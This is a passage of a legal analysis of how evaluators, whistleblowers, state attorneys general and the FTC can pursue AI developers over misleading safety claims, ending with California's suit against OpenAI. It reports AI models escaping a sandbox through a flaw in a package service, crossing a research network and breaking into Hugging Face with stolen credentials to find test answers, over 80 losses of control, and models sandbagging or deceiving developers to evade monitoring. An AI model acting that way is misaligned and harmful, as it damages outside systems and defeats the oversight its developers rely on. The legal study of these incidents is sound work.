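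Nonprofit evaluators may have even less to claim. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and that companies have supplied access and tokens (the units used to measure model use). METR could therefore claim mainly for staff time, since it has no unpaid fee to recover and little computing cost. Transluce is also working unpaid, and OpenAI is covering the cost of computing.

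Small damages can make it easier to get a court order requiring the developer to perform its contract, because courts usually order performance only when money would be an inadequate substitute. An evaluator that needs missing test records or a public correction can argue that no payment would replace them. A judge is much more likely to agree if the contract clearly promises the records or the correction.

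The evaluator may also have a claim for fraudulent inducement, meaning that the developer lied to persuade it to sign. It would have to prove the elements of fraud, for example that the developer said before signing that the standard trial was the only one and knew this was false. The evaluator could then ask a court to cancel the contract, or keep the contract and claim damages. Cancellation might release it from some of its promises, although trade-secret law would still protect the developer's secrets. A lie told after signing could not have induced the contract, but it might support an ordinary fraud claim.

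Fraud claims can bring punitive damages, which contract claims generally cannot, so courts try to stop claimants from relabelling every broken promise as fraud. *Robinson Helicopter Co. v. Dana Corp.* (2004) shows when both claims can succeed. Dana changed how it made a helicopter clutch but kept certifying that the part met the agreed specification. A jury awarded Robinson, the helicopter maker, about $1.5 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages, and the California Supreme Court held that the contract did not bar the fraud claim. A developer's false certificate about a tested model would be similar, but the court stressed that Dana's false certificates had exposed Robinson to liability if a clutch failed and injured someone. An evaluator would have to show comparable exposure to liability, perhaps to customers who relied on its published finding.

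### Contract terms that would help

The most useful term in an evaluation contract is a warranty, a contractual promise that a fact is true. The developer could warrant that the tested model is the one it will release, identify both by hash, and list any differences in tools or filters. Developers often keep changing a model until release, so they may refuse to promise that it will stay the same. A workable warranty would require them to report every later change and let the evaluator retest or withdraw its finding. A second warranty should cover the completeness of the test records, because a developer can supply the right model and still hide the worst test run.

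Warranties also reduce disputes over whether the evaluator relied on the developer's statements. In *CBS Inc. v. Ziff-Davis Publishing Co.* (1990), New York's highest court let a buyer enforce a warranty about a business's finances even though the buyer had doubted the figures before completing the purchase, because it had paid for the promise whether or not it believed the facts. Later decisions limit this rule when the seller reveals the truth and the buyer goes ahead without objecting. An evaluator that learns of the unrestricted trial from the developer during a project should therefore reserve its rights in writing before continuing.

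The contract should also create a duty to correct. It could require the developer to tell the evaluator about an error within ten working days of discovering it, and to publish the correction wherever it published the original claim. Without this duty, a developer that made an honest statement about a model's capabilities and later discovered that the model had been sandbagging might be able to stay silent.

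Agreed damages, which lawyers call liquidated damages, would spare the evaluator from proving its exact loss. US courts generally enforce a reasonable forecast of the harm and reject a sum designed to punish. In the example, the parties could agree on $120,000 for a repeat review plus the expected cost of correcting the public record. A $50 million payment would be hard to defend if the evaluator's own losses could never be near that amount.

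English law gives the parties more freedom to set in advance the sum payable for a breach. In *ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator had suffered no direct financial loss. The operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free, and the charge was not out of proportion to it. An evaluator could argue that it has a legitimate interest in the accuracy of its findings, but it would still have to justify the amount.

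The evaluator should seek a promise like Anthropic's not to veto publication, a fixed maximum delay, and the right to describe every important redaction. It also needs the right to stop the developer from quoting a finding the evaluator has withdrawn. Any cap on damages should exclude fraud. But evaluators have limited bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes these terms can often choose someone else. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but most outside testing still depends on what developers agree to.

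### The employee's choice of recipient

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) summarises reports that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, but the dispute shows the risk of taking information to an evaluator when the law protects only reports made to particular recipients.

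California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose safety problems, and from using contracts or policies to prevent those disclosures. These protections cover disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They do not extend to disclosures to METR, a journalist or the public.

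The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include its ban on certain false statements. In a case about misleading tests, a violation is likely to be easier to show, because the employee can compare the published report with the test logs and doesn't need to predict a disaster.

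SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model. An engineer whose job is to measure dangerous capabilities should qualify, but a salesperson who sees the 45% result probably would not. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, so it also doesn't protect outside evaluators' staff or a freelance tester who ran the unrestricted trial.

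California's older whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, partly fills the gap for employees. It protects employees in any role who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The salesperson could therefore report a suspected false statement. SB 53 adds protection for risk staff who report a serious danger, even if the developer has broken no law.

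An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A written report through that channel creates evidence that the company received a warning, which could later help prove scienter.

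### Reporting to the European Commission

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider of AI models. They can report suspected breaches of the EU AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with officials. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act.

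The directive covers many of the people SB 53 omits, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, shareholders and people who work for suppliers. A person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but may report it to an authority without first complaining internally. If the employer then takes action against them, it must prove that it had properly justified grounds unrelated to the report. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove these rights.

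The directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example when an authority misses the legal deadline to act or when the public is in imminent danger. Going straight to a newspaper without such a reason is riskier. National laws put the directive into effect, so an engineer employed in Paris can rely on it much more confidently than one employed in San Francisco, even if both report the same model to the AI Office.

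### Securities whistleblowers and the federal AI bill

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Employees, contractors and evaluator staff can all qualify, but the rules exclude or restrict some people, including certain lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. The tip must concern a possible securities violation, such as a company telling investors that its model had passed every danger test when it had not. A lie that reached only a contracted evaluator would usually not qualify.

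SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid a $225,000 penalty because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's employee agreements broke the same rule, as *The Washington Post* reported.

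An employee's remedy for retaliation can depend on whether they had already reported to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act offers reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who is fired after telling only a manager about misleading claims to investors cannot get these remedies. If the developer is a public company, the engineer may still have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects internal reports of suspected securities fraud.

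Federal law offers no comparable protection to people who report AI dangers that don't involve investors or another specific area of law. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to provide it. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department did not decide in time. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make workers waive these rights. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The bill offers no protection unless Congress enacts it, so an employee would need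 to check its status before relying on it.

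## Penalties under state frontier AI laws

California's attorney general can already sue a developer that misstates the dangers of its models. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois will be able to do the same from 1 January 2027. The three states' laws use nearly identical wording to prohibit misleading statements, and none requires proof of fraud. However, the maximum penalties are small relative to the size of the companies, and in each state only the attorney general can decide whether to sue.

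### California's ban on misleading statements

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year together with their affiliates, must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they test for and limit catastrophic risk. They must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

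A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Meta's use of a specially tuned Llama 4 on a popularity leaderboard would fall outside the ban, however misleading it was.

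The claim in the pathogen example that "the model showed no meaningful uplift" would probably fall inside it. The developer could argue that the model only repeated publicly available information, which SB 53 excludes. The developer's own trials weaken that argument, because people did far better with the unrestricted model than with a search engine.

SB 53 exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless statement can therefore still lead to a penalty, which makes the standard closer to negligence than to fraud. If an engineer knew about the 45% result but the person who wrote the safety report did not, a fraud claim could fail. The attorney general could still argue under SB 53 that it was unreasonable to publish a conclusion about uplift without asking the testers for all their results. If the model had secretly underperformed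 and nobody had reason to suspect it, the exemption should protect the developer.

The ban extends beyond published documents, so a false written answer to a contracted evaluator could be a violation if it concerned catastrophic risk. However, the evaluator would have to persuade the attorney general to sue.

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the reduction among the changes legislators made to address opposition, along with the good-faith exception and the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. The smallest companies that can face the penalty have about $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

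SB 53 bans all frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section covers only large ones. A start-up that spends heavily on computing before it has much revenue could violate the ban without facing an SB 53 penalty. The section also doesn't empower courts to order a correction or the withdrawal of a model, so the attorney general would need another law to seek either.

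### What developers must report about their tests

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of evaluators, and can publish these in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so giving METR a model to test does not itself trigger a report.

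These summaries cover assessments that the developer made under its own framework. If the framework required only the standard trial, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report the unrestricted one, but the omission could still make the claim of "no meaningful uplift" misleading. If the framework also required the unrestricted trial, omitting its result could be a separate violation, because the developer would have failed to publish a compliant report.

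Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator who obtains that information can compare what the developer knew with what it published.

The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outside evaluators cannot compare them with their own findings. A false summary would still violate the ban on false statements.

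### New York and Illinois

The ban in New York's first version of its law, passed in 2025, applied only if a developer misled people "knowingly" and in documents that the law required, according to the National Law Review. Legislators have since replaced that text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's wording, so the attorney general no longer has to prove knowledge and can act on statements outside the required documents. In return, developers gained the good-faith exception and lower penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

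New York's RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles matters such as capability thresholds and outside testing. California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them, so a vague framework would be harder to defend in New York. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can adopt further reporting requirements, which could include fuller accounts of test conditions.

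Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same ban, exception and maximum penalties as New York's. Developers must provide their summaries of test results in a machine-readable format to make their claims easier to check. The duty to publish a framework begins in 2028, but from 2027 a large developer that already has one must not mislead anyone about following it.

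| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); penalties only for large ones (over $500 million in revenue) | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Which statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following their framework | Same | Same |
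| State of mind | No proof of intent needed; exception for statements both reasonable and in good faith | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date of the ban | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

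### Misleading an Illinois auditor

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which includes the reporting duties and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could therefore conclude that a safety report misled the public, but the Act does not require auditors to repeat capability tests.

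The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to prove later what the developer showed them. An auditor should at least keep a list of the documents it saw and any it requested but did not receive. The Act already requires the audit report to describe the information the auditor reviewed.

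The Act has no separate rule against misleading an auditor. If the developer tells the auditor that the unrestricted trial never took place, the general ban should cover the lie, because the lie concerns catastrophic risk. If the developer says nothing and withholds the trial records, the attorney general could argue that the developer failed to have the kind of audit the Act requires, which also carries a penalty. That argument is less certain, because the penalty section mentions a failure to have an audit performed, and the developer would reply that an auditor did perform one.

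Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so they may need an investigative demand to see the evidence behind a finding. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

### How a court might count violations

The maximum penalty depends on the number of violations, but none of the three laws defines a violation. Suppose the developer makes the "no meaningful uplift" claim in its safety report, in a letter to an evaluator and in a confidential summary for each state's officials. The developer would argue that it made one false claim and repeated it. An attorney general would argue that each communication was a separate statement to a different audience.

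If each communication is a separate violation, the maximum penalty for all three is $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois, or $17 million altogether. The New York and Illinois maximums apply only if the second and third communications count as "subsequent" violations without an earlier court finding, and the laws are unclear on this. If the courts in all three states treat the three communications as one violation, the combined maximum is $3 million.

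A developer can also break several rules with one report. It may make a misleading statement about risk, omit a required result and conceal that it ignored its own framework. The attorney general could then allege a false statement, a deficient report and a failure to follow the framework, each with its own penalty.

The statutes give little support for counting each day as a separate violation, which would produce much larger penalties. New York and Illinois set a daily penalty of $1,000 for false information in a separate registration form, which mainly covers ownership and contact details. A developer could point out that the same legislators did not write a daily penalty for misleading safety claims. Counting each reader as a separate violation is even less plausible, since 10,000 readers would raise California's maximum to $10 billion.

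### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief executive had said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

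OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy evaluations, and that its internal experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

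The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The good-faith exception would help OpenAI against only one of two claims. If the attorney general alleged that OpenAI had misled people about its compliance, a sincere and reasonable reading of unclear wording would be a defence. But SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and the exception does not cover that. A court would have to decide what the framework meant and, if it accepted OpenAI's reading, whether the model had long-range autonomy. The second question would be difficult because a low score on a proxy task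 may reflect weak elicitation.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there was no public outcome by early December 2026. A week after Nolan's article, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. Only his office can collect an SB 53 penalty, so its resources matter.

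The dispute also shows why a developer might prefer a loosely worded framework. Developers choose most of their own commitments, and precise ones are easier to break. SB 53 lets a developer change its commitments, but it must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. A critic could argue that a supposed clarification in a safety report was really a material modification.

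### Why the Hugging Face incident did not trigger a report

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

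SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the term covers only four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
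- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion, so the first three definitions did not apply. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the third definition covers a break-in at another company only if it physically hurts someone. This gap exists because legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the committee's analysis of the bill.

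The fourth category is harder to rule out. SB 53 excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking. A better reason to think the duty to report did not apply is that this category covers only deception of the developer, while the public accounts describe a technical escape and the deception of Hugging Face. The duty could apply if investigators found that the models had also deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring, and that this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

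New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but that does not help if an event falls outside those categories. Even a reportable incident may stay hidden from evaluators, because all three states exempt these reports from public-records requests. Once the incident is public, an evaluator could still use it as evidence that an earlier claim about the developer's test controls was false. The ban on misleading statements is separate from the duty to report, so a developer with nothing to report can still face a penalty for describing its controls inaccurately.

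The gap did not prevent an investigation. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the incident in September. The state sued in November, and the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

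In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change might be needed but could burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

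### Federal challenges

Congress could displace all three laws. In November 2025, a provision proposed for the annual defence bill would have preempted state laws on AI risks. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

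By December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing the three statutes. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation. In October, Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from Trump. A voluntary framework does not preempt state law, because preemption requires binding federal law.

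SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if a federal testing agreement required the developer to keep certain results secret, the developer could argue that it did not have to publish them in California. All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own Act, but only if those rules also require equivalent independent audits.

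Developers can also challenge state laws as unconstitutional. According to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in late 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI Act. The California case had reached a federal appeals court by July 2026, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

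Neither case concerns the frontier AI laws, but if the courts decided that forcing a company to disclose its training data violated free speech, developers could use the same argument against compulsory safety reports. The ban on misleading statements would be easier to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to deceptive commercial speech. If only the ban survived, a developer could still be penalized for a false safety report, but it could avoid that risk by not publishing a report.

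## Consumer-protection suits by state attorneys general and the FTC

The state frontier AI laws cover only a few kinds of statement, and their penalties are small. Older consumer-protection laws cover almost any misleading claim a company makes to sell something, including a claim about how it tested its product. They also let the government obtain an order requiring the company to change its practices. The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce. The states have similar statutes.

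The government has less to prove than a fraud plaintiff does because its suit aims to stop a misleading practice rather than compensate a victim. It doesn't have to prove reliance or harm, and it usually doesn't have to prove scienter.

### The FTC's test for deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, so it would read a safety report for corporate software buyers as such a buyer would. It also looks at the overall impression, and accurate fine print does not always correct a misleading headline.

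A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it tells buyers that tests support the claim, it must also have the level of support it says it has. In the pathogen example, the FTC could argue that a developer that left out the unrestricted trial lacked the evidence its claim of "no meaningful uplift" implied. The FTC would not need to prove that the model could help a terrorist.

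The FTC brought a case of this kind in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The settlement did not require any payment, but it barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers.

Workado had made its product look better than it was. A developer that hides a dangerous ability may have a better argument that its deception was not material. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, but the developer could reply that the danger falls on people other than its customers and that many customers would prefer the more capable model. The FTC's case would be stronger if the developer used its safety results to win customers, for example by sending the results to a university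 that asked whether students could misuse the model.

A lie told only to a regulator or a contracted evaluator does not deceive consumers, but it can if the company advertises the result. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2016 the FTC sued over advertisements that called the cars "clean". Volkswagen repaid buyers more than $9.5 billion under settlements with the FTC and private plaintiffs.

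### What the FTC can order and collect

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Many companies settle by accepting an order, which often lasts 20 years and can cover more than the original claim. An order against a developer could require it to keep complete test records, have reliable evidence for future capability claims, and correct what it told customers.

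Refunds are harder for the FTC to obtain than an order against the deceptive conduct. For decades the agency obtained them under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not authorise such awards, after a lower court had used it to order a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19. But if the company has broken no specific FTC rule, the agency must first obtain a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is more than it has to prove for the order itself.

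The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can do so only if the company broke a specific rule or knowingly engaged in a practice the FTC had already condemned in a litigated case. A company that violates an existing FTC order faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, under the rate set in 2025. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. If a developer's first misleading report led to an FTC order, a second could therefore cost it far more.

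Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told the agency to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The order concerned what customers might do with the tool, so its withdrawal is only weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a developer's false claims about its own tests.

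### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The state needs to prove only one of these three grounds, which lawyers call prongs.

The unlawful prong lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. The attorney general could argue that a misleading statement prohibited by SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice, and then ask the court to order a correction, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide for.

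The state can satisfy the fraudulent prong just by showing that members of the public are likely to be deceived. The prong has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, so a developer that announced "the model cannot provide meaningful uplift" could be liable even if the model had misled it by secretly underperforming in every test, although an honest mistake should reduce the penalty.

The unfair prong is the least predictable because some courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy in existing law. The prong might apply to a developer that skipped an important test and made no claim about it.

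These rules apply beyond advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a suit proceed over press releases and letters, some sent to university presidents and athletic directors, in which Nike defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court treated these statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to likely buyers. An AI developer's safety report could fit that description. The developer would answer that the report contributes to a scientific debate, which has stronger constitutional protection.

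A court can issue an injunction and order restitution, which returns money to the people who paid it. Since 2024 the attorney general has also been able to seek disgorgement, the surrender of profits made through the violation. Public prosecutors, but not private plaintiffs, can ask for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), nonprofits suing five AI developers under the same law ask only for an injunction.

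At $2,500 per violation, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million penalty, and courts have counted violations generously. California sued Johnson & Johnson for marketing pelvic mesh implants without properly disclosing their risks. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false-advertising law. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as printed brochures, as violations. The appeals court removed about $42 million for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said. A court could count violations the same way if a developer sent a misleading safety report to thousands of customers.

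### People v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI under this law on 16 November 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is about whether OpenAI tested its models safely, not whether it understated their capabilities. The state cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company knew the danger. The case is relevant to misled evaluators because part of it concerns what OpenAI told the public about its testing.

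The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but does not mention SB 53. The state may still be relying on SB 53, because the unlawful prong of the Unfair Competition Law allows it to use other statutes within an unfair-competition claim.

The suit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint describes around 1,200 AI agents taking part in a message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

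According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models for experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI never built the continuous monitoring system that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

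The complaint also lists attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission makes it much easier for the state to prove that the problem recurred, though the number alone does not show how serious each incident was.

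The state is seeking an injunction, disgorgement, an end to the alleged nuisance, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted the 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum penalty would total $400,000. Counting each of the 17,600 hostile actions would raise it to $88 million, and counting each person who received OpenAI's assurances could raise it much further. For a company of OpenAI's size, an injunction restricting how it tests models would probably matter more than any of these penalties except one based on the number of people who received the assurances.

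A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger everyone who depends on internet-connected computers, and that the public should not have to pay for its own protection. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting the use of lead paint inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. But the lead was already on people's walls, while much of the danger from OpenAI's testing comes from attacks that have not happened yet.

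### The subpoena dispute

The attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents.

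In California, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce an investigative subpoena, and a company that disobeys the court's order risks punishment for contempt. If the attorney general sues, the office can also seek the same records through discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. An evaluator has neither power, so it has good reason to report its suspicions to an attorney general. An incomplete response does not prove that the company's earlier statements were false, since the company may have legitimate objections, such as legal privilege or the security of its systems.

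In early August, several other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the escape, in a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the company's oversight and safeguards. If a developer gives different accounts to different states, the inconsistencies can be used as evidence against it.

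### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the company maintains that it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

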